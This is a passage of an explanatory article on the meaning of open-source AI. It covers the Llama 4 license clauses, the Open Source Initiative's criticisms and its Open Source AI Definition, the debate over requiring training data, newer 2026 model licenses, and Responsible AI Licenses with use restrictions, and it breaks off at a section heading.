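# What Counts as Open-Source AI: Licenses, Openwashing and the Open Source Initiative's Definition

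## Open source software, AI model releases and the Llama license

"Open-source AI" is a common name for artificial intelligence models that developers publish for others to download, run and change. The name comes from software, where "open source" has had a fairly exact meaning since 1998. Its meaning for AI is less settled, and companies have used it for releases that differ widely in what they include and what users may do with them.

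Most of the later arguments go back to Llama, a family of language models that Meta began publishing in February 2023. Meta called the models open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves software licenses under it, replied that they were not. Judging this dispute requires distinguishing what a release contains from the terms attached to it, because a company can be open with one and restrictive with the other.

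### What a model release can contain

A programmer writes software as source code, which a machine turns into a program. To make an AI model, a developer writes training code and runs it on a very large body of data, producing a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Those numbers are the model, in the sense that nothing will run without them.

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever else the developer withholds and whatever terms apply. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. The developer cannot switch the model off or monitor how it is used. Meta confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it has no access to what people type into a downloaded Llama model or to what the model produces. Users still need suitable hardware, and the weights of Kimi K3,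 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes.

The other parts matter in different ways:

- Inference code loads the weights and produces output from them. Without it, or a description good enough to rewrite it, the weights are an inert file.
- Training code shows how the developer made the model, and lets a recipient repeat the procedure on other data.
- Training data lets outsiders check what went in (copyrighted books, private information, the answers to benchmark tests) and, if they can afford the computing, take something out and train again. Developers often keep it back.
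- Documentation covers how the model works, how well it did in tests and where it is known to fail.

The definition of "Llama 4" in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) includes the trained weights and code for inference, training and fine-tuning, but does not list training data. It covers only what Meta distributes on its download page.

### What "open source" means for software

The older idea is free software, which the Free Software Foundation has promoted since the 1980s. It rests on four freedoms: to use a program, study it, modify it and share it, for any purpose and without asking permission. The Foundation numbers them from zero, so the freedom to run the program is "freedom 0".

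OSI's Open Source Definition (OSD) turns much the same idea into ten criteria for licenses, three of which come up repeatedly in arguments about AI.

Criterion 2 requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to use when changing the program. A company cannot publish only the compiled program, or deliberately scrambled source, and call the result open. The "preferred form for modification" is much less clear for a model. Fine-tuning starts from the weights, but changing what the model originally learned requires the data and the training code. OSI tried to settle this in 2024 with a separate Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

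Criteria 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition apply to AI models as written. A license may not discriminate against persons or groups (criterion 5) or fields of endeavor (criterion 6), so a license that bars commercial use or use in genetic research is not open source.

A license can meet these tests and still impose many conditions. Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use if people keep the copyright and license notices, and Apache 2.0 also grants permission to use the contributors' patents. The GNU General Public License requires anyone who distributes a modified program to offer its source on the same terms, which OSI also accepts. An author may set conditions on how people redistribute the work but may not restrict who uses it or for what purpose.

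A copyright permission differs from a contract in what it can control and whom it binds. Copyright law reserves copying, adapting and distributing to the owner, who can allow others to do these things on conditions. Someone who does them without meeting the conditions infringes copyright, even if they never promised to comply. However, the owner can't use copyright to control acts that it doesn't reserve. A contract rests on agreement, so it can cover matters well beyond copyright, such as what a customer names a product, but it generally binds only the people who agreed to it.

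The MIT license is worded as a permission ("Permission is hereby granted"). Meta's Llama license grants rights within a contract, and anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or distributes any part of the materials, agrees "to be bound". The difference matters in practice because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, and therefore about how far anyone could enforce such terms.

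### The Llama 4 license, clause by clause

The Llama 4 license took effect on 5 April 2025. It gives recipients a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify the materials and to make derivative works, and they own the modifications they make. On its own, this grant is about as broad as a permissive license. The license also refers to the model as "Meta's proprietary Llama 4". That is an odd description of a model Meta promoted as open source, though strictly it only means that Meta keeps ownership.

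Under the Llama license, anyone who distributes the model, or a product or service containing it, must provide a copy of the agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. Meta explains in its FAQ that if a developer publishes a four-page article about a new tool, mentioning Llama only on the last page or in a footnote would not be prominent enough.

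A developer who uses Llama or its outputs to create, train or improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the start of its name. If a company trains a model of its own design on a million practice questions written by Llama, the rule applies even though the model contains none of Meta's weights. Meta addresses a nearly identical case in its FAQ, adding that such a model need not carry the "Built with Llama" notice. The naming rule is an example of a term that looks more like a contractual promise than a condition on copying. It is looser than the terms for Llama 2 and Llama 3, which did not let people train other models on the outputs. Meta began to allow this with Llama 3.1.

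The license incorporates Meta's separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which contains a long list of use restrictions, meaning terms that forbid certain purposes. Much of the list covers activities that are already illegal, such as terrorism, trafficking, fraud and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law. Other entries go further and forbid using Llama 4 for military purposes, warfare, espionage, nuclear industries, or the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery. Users also may not present its outputs as human-made, and they must tell end users about known dangers of their system.

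How far the prohibitions reach depends partly on how Meta interprets them. In its FAQ, Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage the city of Burlington's grid, and says this is not allowed. A German firm registered as an operator of critical infrastructure may use Llama, but not to operate that infrastructure. Researchers and government agencies whose use is banned can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case. This may be sensible, but the four freedoms were meant to make asking permission unnecessary.

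If the products and services of a licensee or its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before a Llama model's release date, the licensee has no rights under the license until Meta grants them. Meta may grant or refuse them "in its sole discretion". For Llama 4, the relevant month is March 2025.

Under the Llama license, a firm with 750 million users in the month before the model's release must ask Meta for a license. A firm with 690 million that month need not, even if it reaches 720 million in June 2025 and a billion two years later, because the wording refers only to the release date. For the same reason, a company founded in 2026 is exempt however large it grows, and the firm with 750 million must still ask even if it shrinks to 300 million.

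The user limit applies separately to each Llama version. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same clause with a release date of 25 September 2024, so a firm that had 690 million users in August 2024 and 710 million in March 2025 could use Llama 3.2 freely but not Llama 4. The count covers all of a firm's products, including those unrelated to Llama, and according to Meta's FAQ it also includes affiliates' users. Two sister companies with 400 million and 350 million users would therefore seem to exceed the limit together, at least if few people use both. People who receive Llama as part of a finished end-user product are exempt.

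In effect, the clause restricts only the few companies that are already very large on the day of release. It hinders Meta's established rivals but hardly affects companies that grow large later.

Meta excludes some EU-based licensees in a clause at the end of Llama 4's acceptable use policy, where a reader might not look for it. For Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text), Meta does not grant the license rights to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. Both models Meta published at launch, Scout and Maverick, were multimodal, so the exclusion covered both.

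End users of someone else's product are exempt, which has some strange results. A start-up in Paris may not build on the model, but a Californian company may have developers in its Paris office do so and then sell the product in France. According to Meta's FAQ, one of those developers could use the model at work but not for a private project at home.

Meta may terminate the Llama license if the licensee breaches any term, and the licensee must then delete the materials and stop using them. Anyone who sues Meta "or any entity", alleging that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property, also loses the license on the day they file. On its face this would cover a novelist who runs Llama and sues over the use of her books in training. Apache 2.0 has a similar provision, but it applies only to patent suits and ends only the patent license. California law governs the Llama agreement,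 and California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction.

### OSI's case against the license, and Meta's answer

In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, published when Llama 2 appeared, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) argued that the license's commercial limit breaks criterion 5, since it treats some users worse than others, and that its acceptable use policy breaks criterion 6. OSI opposes restrictions on fields of use because nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel, for example, ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. OSI objected even to the requirement that users obey the law, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust.

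After Llama 3, the Open Source Initiative returned to the subject in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It endorsed the Free Software Foundation's evaluation of the Llama 3.1 license and listed the failures as freedom 0 and criteria 5 and 6. It also stressed that the newer AI definition is not needed to reach this result. That seems right, because these criteria concern who may use a thing and for what, so they apply to a file of weights as easily as to a program, regardless of what counts as a model's source code. The clauses of the Llama 4 license match those of Llama 3.2 apart from names, dates and links, so the same argument applies to it.

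The user limit and the ban on running critical infrastructure are enough to make the license fail the OSD, but some of OSI's supporting points are weaker. OSI complained that newer licenses exclude "any persons in the European Union" from using the model, but the exclusion in Llama 4 covers only multimodal models and does not apply to end users. OSI also cited controlled substances as a socially useful field that Meta had closed off. The Llama 4 policy lists them under activities that risk death or bodily harm, and the entry arguably does not cover ordinary pharmaceutical research.

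In its FAQ, Meta responds to the question "Are Llama models open source?" by saying that they come under "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse, but it doesn't answer yes or no. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes the license as "permissive" with certain restrictions, which is not how software lawyers use that word.

The risk of misuse explains the acceptable use policy but not the user limit, because a company just above 700 million users is no more likely to build a weapon than one just below. OSI said it did not question Meta's wish to limit competitive use, only that doing so means the license is not open source. The two sides barely disagree about what the license permits, but they disagree about whether to call it open source.

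Meta has kept using the term "open source." *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a 6,500-word essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American "open source models" ought to be the best in the world. Here, as in many developers' usage, "open source" means roughly the same as "open-weight": people can download the model's weights. This usage is defensible as a description of how the term has drifted, but it gives up the promise OSI cares about, that users never have to ask for permission.

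### How the terms have diverged

AI models used to have fairly simple license terms, with Llama's the prominent exception. By 2026 the terms varied much more, and the software developer Simon Willison has kept a running record of the odder licenses in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT license with one added requirement, that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. In December 2025 the French company Mistral also released Devstral 2 under a "modified MIT" license, but its version granted no rights to any company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. Mistral released the smaller model alongside it under the standard Apache 2.0 license.

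In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive license than K2's. The new license still opens with the MIT wording and keeps the display rule, but it adds a condition for "Model as a Service" businesses, meaning those that give customers fairly direct access to a model through a programming interface. Such a business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any consecutive 12 months.

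Unlike Meta's user limit, this test continues to apply as a firm grows. A hosting start-up with revenue of $1.5 million a month takes in $18 million a year and doesn't have to negotiate with Moonshot, but at $1.8 million a month it takes in $21.6 million and does. The total includes the whole group's revenue from any source, so a large cloud company is over the threshold on its first day of hosting, even if hosting earns it almost nothing. Companies that use K3 internally or through Moonshot's certified partners are exempt. A company that builds K3 into a feature of its own app is not a hosting business under the definition, though it may have to show the name.

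The K3 license lists no forbidden purposes, though it requires compliance with applicable law. It would still fail the OSD because it treats one kind of business worse than others. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than open source.

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run locally, under Apache 2.0. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called this a step up from the old Llama licenses, and it is, because Apache 2.0 has none of the terms described above: the user limit, the naming rule, the use policy and the European exclusion.

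The same day, Meta said it would also open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. It released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, with additional safety training but on different terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that hosting firms that charge for access to the model must sign a separate agreement once their gross revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million, that products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and that nobody may use the model for military purposes or in critical infrastructure.

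| Model and date | Who needs a separate agreement | Required label | Forbidden purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Firms with over 700 million monthly users just before release | "Built with Llama"; "Llama" in the names of models trained on it | A long list, including military use and critical infrastructure |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Model-hosting businesses with group revenue over $20 million in 12 months | "Kimi K3", on large commercial products only | None beyond applicable law |
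| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Nobody | License notices only | None |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Hosting companies with gross revenue over $20 million in 12 months | "Built with Muse Spark Open" | Military use and critical infrastructure |

The commercial worry seems to have shifted. In 2025 Meta was guarding against a few giant rivals. The 2026 terms from Meta and Moonshot target companies that would rent out the model and keep the income, and the threshold is low enough to cover fairly small ones. Both Meta and Mistral released their small model under the open license and kept the restrictions for the large one, as one would expect if the restrictions are meant to protect revenue.

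The vocabulary has changed less. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open uses only the term "open-weight", but *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), published the same day by Meta's PyTorch team, calls the model "a top open source choice for safety". The model's license disqualifies it as open source for the same reasons as Llama's.

Muse Glimmer is the harder case because there is no problem with its license. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, announced it as "open source!" in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, head of the British industry body OpenUK, agreed that Glimmer has a true open source license without commercial restrictions. But she would not call the model fully open source, since Meta released the weights and withheld the training data, code and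 other components. Glimmer meets criteria 5 and 6, so whether it is open source depends on criterion 2 and on whether weights alone can count as the source of a model.

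## The Open Source Initiative's definition and the dispute over training data

When the Open Source Initiative (OSI) began considering what counts as a model's source in 2022, nobody had a clear answer. Its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), released on 28 October 2024, lists what a developer must provide so that others can modify a trained model on much the same footing as its maker. The list includes weights and code but not always the training data, and most of the argument since has been about that omission.

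### How OSI reached version 1.0

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began its work on a definition of open-source AI with podcasts and panels. Mo Zhou of Debian, the Linux project whose guidelines became the Open Source Definition, was an early guest and explained why Debian would not distribute AI models any time soon. OSI first planned to finish in 2025. According to its record of the process, its partners unanimously worried that this was too slow, because companies were already abusing the term and EU regulators might define it first. The board set a deadline of October 2024 and required real examples of systems that met the definition, which ruled out any definition that no existing model could meet.

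In early 2024, four groups of volunteers each examined one system (BLOOM, OpenCV, Llama 2 or Pythia) and voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share it. In the results, training code, inference code, architecture and parameters were "required", data-processing code was "likely required" and training datasets were only "maybe required". OSI set the cutoff just above "maybe required", a choice it admits was arbitrary. It wanted to test whether a definition that did not require the dataset would still admit Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, while excluding Llama, Grok and Phi.

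Testing a definition against clear cases is reasonable, but it makes the vote weaker evidence than OSI later suggested. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that the volunteers found data to be a lower priority and that the next phase confirmed this. The volunteers had said "maybe", and the next phase could show only that the definition sorted familiar models as OSI hoped. OSI's own record also lists critics' complaints that the process was undemocratic and the choice of volunteers biased. Two of the eight members of the Llama 2 group worked for Meta.

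### What the definition requires

The definition applies the four freedoms to AI systems and makes access to the preferred form for modification a precondition for them. As the Open Source Initiative spells it out in version 1.0, that form has three parts:

- Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". It covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it, and where to get whatever is publicly available or obtainable from third parties. It must come under OSI-approved terms.
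- Code means the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data, under OSI-approved licenses.
- Parameters are the weights and other settings, under OSI-approved terms. OSI chose the word "terms" because it's unclear whether weights need a license at all.

The same rules apply to weights released without the rest of the system. "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and code used to produce them, so a permissive license on the weights alone does not meet the definition.

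OSI sorts training data into four classes according to what the law lets a developer do with it, and allows all four.

| Class of data | What it covers | What the developer must provide, according to OSI's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, change and reshare | The data |
| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as it stays online | Full details of where to find it, and a description in case it disappears |
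| Obtainable | Data that others can get, possibly for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for reasons it can explain, such as personal information | A detailed account of what it is, how the developer collected it and what its characteristics are |

The definition's most disputed provision concerns data, yet its text and its FAQ differ on what must be shared. The text calls for descriptions and lists, while the duty to share open data appears only in the FAQ, which also counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open source program offices, likewise list the actual dataset, "when allowed". Suppose a company pays its staff to write 50,000 practice questions, owns them and wants to keep them private. Under the text of the definition, a thorough description seems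 to be enough. Under the FAQ, the company could legally share the questions and therefore should, unless commercial secrecy counts as an explainable reason.

In law, a "skilled person" is someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence to do a particular job. In OSI's example, a hospital trains a model on patient records that it cannot publish, but describes them so fully that a second hospital can assemble a dataset of identical structure from its own patients. The second hospital can then use the published code to train its own version. Its weights will differ from the original's, which the definition allows because even the original developer can rarely repeat a training run exactly.

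The definition doesn't specify how close a system must be to count as "substantially equivalent", or how much money the skilled person has. With a small model, someone could check by trying to build an equivalent system. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) puts the pretraining of a 275-million-parameter model at about a day on a single machine with eight chips. Only a few companies could afford to try this with the largest models, and everyone else would have to judge from the documentation.

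### Which models passed

In mid-2024 volunteers checked 13 systems against drafts of the definition. Most could not finish, because they could not find the necessary documents on the internet. OSI still published these results:

- Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (both LLM360) and T5 (Google) passed.
- BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the license or other legal terms.
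- Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

These results are a thin basis for a list of approved models. The volunteers worked from versions 0.0.6 to 0.0.8 of the definition, LLM360 certified itself, and three of Pythia's four reviewers came from EleutherAI. OSI describes the results as part of a learning process and says they are "not certifications of any kind". It concluded that it should keep reviewing legal documents, as it does for software, but not individual systems. Developers and their critics therefore have no official body to confirm their claims about whether a system complies.

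### Olmo 3, Muse Glimmer and Llama 4

Olmo 3 is a family of language models that Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released in November 2025 and updated the following month. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes a release of the whole "model flow", meaning every dataset, training stage and checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training). The main dataset, Dolma 3, holds 6 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, from the web, scientific literature and code, and Ai2's press release on Business Wire describes it as open to inspection and reuse. This exceeds the requirement for data information. Ai2 also publishes the training code, and the models are licensed under Apache 2.0, according to VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*. Olmo 3 therefore appears to meet all three requirements. However, text from the web usually belongs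 to somebody, so Ai2 takes a legal risk by republishing it, which OSI does not require.

Muse Glimmer meets the definition's requirement for parameters because its license, Apache 2.0, is OSI-approved. It fails the requirement for data information. The model card, Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, describes the training data in one sentence, as publicly available data, data from third parties, and information from Meta's own products and services, which vendors and staff then curated. It names no dataset or supplier, so a skilled person could not begin to rebuild the model from this description. Meta also distilled Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark, training it to imitate that model, so anyone rebuilding Glimmer would also need information about Muse Spark. Glimmer fails the code requirement too because, as Saini reports, Meta withheld the training code, although people can run the model with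 freely available software.

Llama 4 fails the definition's requirements for parameters and code because both come under Meta's own license. On data, Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) criticized Meta for releasing the earlier Llama models without any information about training data, and the Llama 4 materials leave out the data too. Meta's move from the Llama license to Apache 2.0 for Glimmer fixed the licensing problem, but did not itself address the disclosure of training data.

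### The case for requiring the data

Many critics think that even developers whose models rival Olmo in openness should have to release their training data, as Ai2 does. A model learns from its training data, so someone without the data has only the finished product to work on. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model does well on a medical exam because the exam questions were in its training set. With Olmo 3, she can search the data for them. With data information alone, she can read that the developer filtered such questions out, but she can't check. The same applies to text that somebody deliberately planted in the data. OSI partly concedes this point in its FAQ, which calls open data the best way to let users study a system.

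The two sides disagree about how developers modify models. OSI argues that practitioners do not necessarily use the original data to change a trained model, which is true of fine-tuning. Ai2 argues that many worthwhile changes involve adding specialist knowledge early in development, and that this is hard when only the final model is released. Ai2 has an interest in the dispute because openness distinguishes its models, but it is also the sort of practitioner whose opinion OSI sought.

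OSI's own rules are also hard to reconcile with its argument. It requires training code because people need it to "fork" a system, meaning to take it in a new direction without the original developer. They wouldn't need that code if fine-tuning the weights were enough, and if they have to retrain the system, they also need data to run the code on. OSI replies that people can substitute other data, but that works only when they have something comparable.

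Richard Fontana, an open source lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, sees agreement only on the minimum requirement that the weights carry a genuine open source license. He also finds "strong arguments" that training data is the equivalent of source code. Open Future, which welcomed the definition and had run a workshop with OSI, also thinks datasets are the component most naturally called the source.

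Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the AI start-up Pleias, makes a more political case in OpenUK's report *AI Openness* (2026). She argues that if a company opens the weights but keeps the data, methods and training code, it has given the public a gift it can take back. This is too strong for a model under Apache 2.0, whose permissions are irrevocable, so people may keep the copy they have. The company can still withhold the next version, and outsiders who lack the data and code will struggle to make one themselves. Stasenko also wrongly includes OLMo among the models that can be taken back this way.

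The two best-known individual critics object mainly to things other than the training data rules. Marco Fioretti interviewed them for FOSS Force about a year after the definition's release, and neither had changed their mind. Amanda Brock of OpenUK, a former OSI board member, thinks the existing Open Source Definition was enough and that a second one has undermined it by encouraging others to write their own. She would define openness separately for software, data and weights, adding a new definition only where there is a gap. Her approach is tidier legally, but it would let a company advertise "open" weights without releasing anything else, which OSAID expressly prevents.

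Bruce Perens, who co-founded OSI and wrote the original definition, also believes that definition can be applied to AI without changes. His main complaint in the interview was that if an AI system remembers conversations, its users become contributors, and that most would rather keep their chats private. This is a fair concern about a service that stores conversations or trains on them, but it has little bearing on a downloaded model, whose weights do not change when somebody talks to it.

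### OSI's answer

OSI replies first that the law often forbids publishing training data, as its critics want. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to have the records published. EU copyright law allows some training on protected works but does not allow the developer to pass the works on. The public domain also varies by country, and OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of Italy's state copyright on the statue of David. Any very large dataset will also contain some copyrighted material by accident, and OSI thinks a model should not lose its open source status when that material is discovered.

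These obstacles are real. If developers had to release all their training data, Pythia's status as open source could depend on a lawsuit over its disputed dataset. But the obstacles show only that some developers cannot publish their data, not that their models should be called open source. Nobody rewrites the Open Source Definition for a programmer who builds on a component she has no right to publish, even if her program is excellent and her reason is good.

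The hospital example supports OSI's case on modification better than its case on study. A second hospital could build an equally useful system from its own patients' scans, but it could not find out that most of the first hospital's scans came from one faulty machine unless the first hospital had noticed and disclosed it. A lone developer with no patients could not build such a system or discover the fault.

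The legal argument is weakest for obtainable data, where the only obstacle may be the price. OSI compares such data to a part that people have to buy for an open hardware design, but a news archive isn't a standard part with many suppliers. Its owner might charge the first AI company $10 million and the second $50 million, or refuse to deal with a competitor. The freedom to modify a system without asking permission is worth much less if people must first negotiate with a publisher.

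OSI's second reply is that requiring full training data would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche of models trained only on open data, while proprietary developers trained on everything else. In the Open Source Initiative's (2024) launch announcement, Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla similarly warned that a pure standard no model builder meets could backfire.

How tiny the niche is depends on what "open data" means. If it means data under an open license, OSI has a point. Pleias's Common Corpus, one of the larger such collections, has about 2 trillion tokens. Ai2 used between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens to pretrain each of its five Olmicro models, the largest of which has only 2.7 billion parameters. Common Corpus has more than four times the tokens used in the smallest run, but less than half of those used in the largest. If "open" just means that anyone can download the data, Dolma 3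 already offers 6 trillion tokens, and Olmo 3 shows that a developer can build a respectable 32-billion-parameter model with such data. Bdeir's claim that no model builder would meet the stricter standard looks wrong, at least on this looser meaning.

The weaker rule has not produced many compliant models either. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that none of the 40 that were not closed qualified as open source AI, with or without open data. Since Olmo 3 seems to qualify, the survey presumably left it out or used a stricter test. Still, the survey suggests that most developers release far less than the required data information, let alone the data itself. OSI's main example of why the exception is needed is a medical model, but none of the 13 systems in its validation exercise was a model of that kind, so the benefit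 of the exception remains largely hypothetical.

The critics have the stronger argument about studying a model, and OSI is right that the law prevents some developers from publishing all their training data. The remaining dispute is mostly about which models should be called open source. Open Future suggested either creating a standard with several tiers or reserving "open source" for models with open data and finding another name for the rest. OSI prefers a single threshold because people need to know whether a system qualifies. That is a good reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

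### OSI's approval as part of the definition

In *Open Source When We Say So*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell objected that OSAID asks for "OSI-approved" licenses and terms rather than open source ones. The older Open Source Definition never mentions OSI, so a license that gave people the right freedoms was open source whether or not OSI had approved it. OSI sometimes declined to approve good licenses because they duplicated others. Under OSAID, a developer could publish all the data, code and weights with permission to do anything, and still not qualify because the license was new and OSI had not approved it. Mitchell acknowledges that the wording may have been an accident.

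The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW-1.1, a license designed to cover a model's weights, code and documentation together, and submitted it to OSI in 2026. NVIDIA plans to use it for future Nemotron models and several other model families, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Releases OpenMDW-1.1, NVIDIA Announces Broad AI Model Family Adoption*. OSI's reviewers were still arguing about the license in late August. One participant pointed out that OSI's review process requires both conformity with the Open Source Definition and "software freedom", and that the two are not equivalent. Michael Dolan (2026), defending the license in *For Approval*, replied that some objections rested on views about what licenses ought to do, and that OSI should not apply new standards to a pending submission.

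The exchange over OpenMDW supports Mitchell, whoever is right. If OSI's approval requires more than meeting the published definition, then so does qualifying as open source AI. In its FAQ, OSI offers some reassurance by saying that terms for parameters must secure the four freedoms to be approved, but it doesn't tell developers what would be enough. OSI could easily fix this by requiring terms that meet the Open Source Definition and treating its approval as good evidence that they do.

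### Where the definition stands

An OSI-approved license alone does not make a model compliant with OSAID, as Muse Glimmer shows, and OSI has had to repeat this as such licenses have spread. OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (August 2026) noted that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report carried OSI-approved licenses, but that this did not mean they met OSAID. It took the use of these licenses as a sign that developers want to show openness in ways the community recognizes.

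When OSI released version 1.0, it said that a committee would suggest revisions every quarter. Two years later, version 1.0 is still the current text. In autumn 2026 OSI began holding small meetings to discuss the definition's future. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) advertises them to people from academia, industry, government and civil society. OSI held the first in Raleigh on 21 October and scheduled another in Barcelona for 27 October. The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, so outsiders may learn what the objections were but not which companies made them.

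## Responsible AI licenses and whether use restrictions can be enforced

Both of OSI's definitions exclude licenses that forbid particular uses, but many developers include such restrictions. The best-known licenses written for this purpose are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). Most don't have user limits or revenue thresholds like those in Meta's and Moonshot's licenses, so they are a better test of whether a developer can release a model to everyone and still control how people use it.

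### How a RAIL license works

RAIL licenses became popular through two models released in 2022, the image generator Stable Diffusion and BLOOM, a multilingual language model from the research collaboration BigScience. Both models' licenses begin by allowing anyone to use, copy, modify and distribute the model free of charge, including for commercial purposes.

BLOOM's license forbids using the model to break the law, spread verifiably false information to harm others, or predict whether somebody will commit a crime, among other things. Stable Diffusion's license forbids using the model to harass people or give medical advice.

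Another clause requires anyone who distributes the model, or a modified version of it, to include the same restrictions in their own terms. The GNU General Public License uses the same mechanism to pass on freedoms rather than prohibitions. A company that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to draw kitchens can sell the result and keep its changes secret, but its customers must still agree not to use the model for medical advice.

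OpenRAIL licenses, the most generous in the RAIL family, are called "Open" because they set no limits besides the forbidden uses. Other RAIL licenses allow only research. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) compared seven licenses with use restrictions, including Llama 2's, and sorted their 77 clauses into 22 types. Almost all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and illegal acts, while only some mentioned medicine or the military.

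### The case for use restrictions

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues proposed such licenses in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), before any of these models existed. They argued that ethical guidelines have no legal force and that legislation takes years, whereas a developer can attach a license immediately. A license also gives developers an alternative to releasing a model without conditions or withholding it, as OpenAI at first did with the full version of GPT-2. All four developers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed described being torn between those two options.

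Developers also know things about their models that legislators do not. Contractor and colleagues describe a weather model that predicts badly outside the northeastern United States because it was trained only on data from that region. They suggest a license clause that forbids using it elsewhere, since people could die if a storm warning is wrong.

Adoption grew quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues found that RAIL licenses rose from 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, or 41,700 models. Many of these were derivatives of a few famous models, so the growth partly reflects people obeying the pass-on clause rather than choosing a RAIL license themselves.

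The share has probably fallen since. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, put it at 12.1% in 2025, compared with 61.5% for open source licenses. That is about 78,000 of almost 650,000 licensed models, nearly twice the earlier number but half the earlier share. They describe this as increasing adoption, but only the number increased. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, counted all licenses written specifically for machine learning and got 19% in April 2025, so the figure depends heavily on which licenses a researcher includes. Some developers have also dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license.

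### Unforeseen uses and vague clauses

Nobody seriously disputes that these licenses fail criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition, and McDuff and colleagues themselves call the conflict with the four freedoms obvious. The disagreement is over whether the restrictions do enough good to justify that conflict.

The weather clause illustrates OSI's objection that nobody can foresee a technology's uses. Suppose a Norwegian team retrains the model on local data and fixes the problem the clause was meant to address, so that the model now predicts Norwegian storms accurately. Using it in Norway would still breach the license. Stable Diffusion's ban on medical advice has the same defect, because it would still apply if a later version became good at giving it. A developer can write in exceptions, and some licenses allow medical use under professional supervision, but the developer then has to predict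 which exceptions people will need.

The other common complaint is that the clauses are vague. An older software license contains the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil", and Contractor and colleagues concede that most users could persuade themselves they comply. Their own sample clause against "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda" is not much better, since political parties disagree about what counts as propaganda. The Stable Diffusion license forbids exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort its members' behavior in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. This clearly covers some scams, but it is unclear whether it covers an advertisement for online gambling.

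Vague wording in a license matters less if a court will eventually interpret it. A hypothetical case with a clear breach helps show whether that is likely. A small laboratory releases an image model under the Stable Diffusion license, which forbids using the model to harass people. A man gets hold of a copy, fine-tunes it and opens a website that turns photographs of real women into fake nudes. The laboratory wants to use the license to stop him.

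### Does the laboratory own anything?

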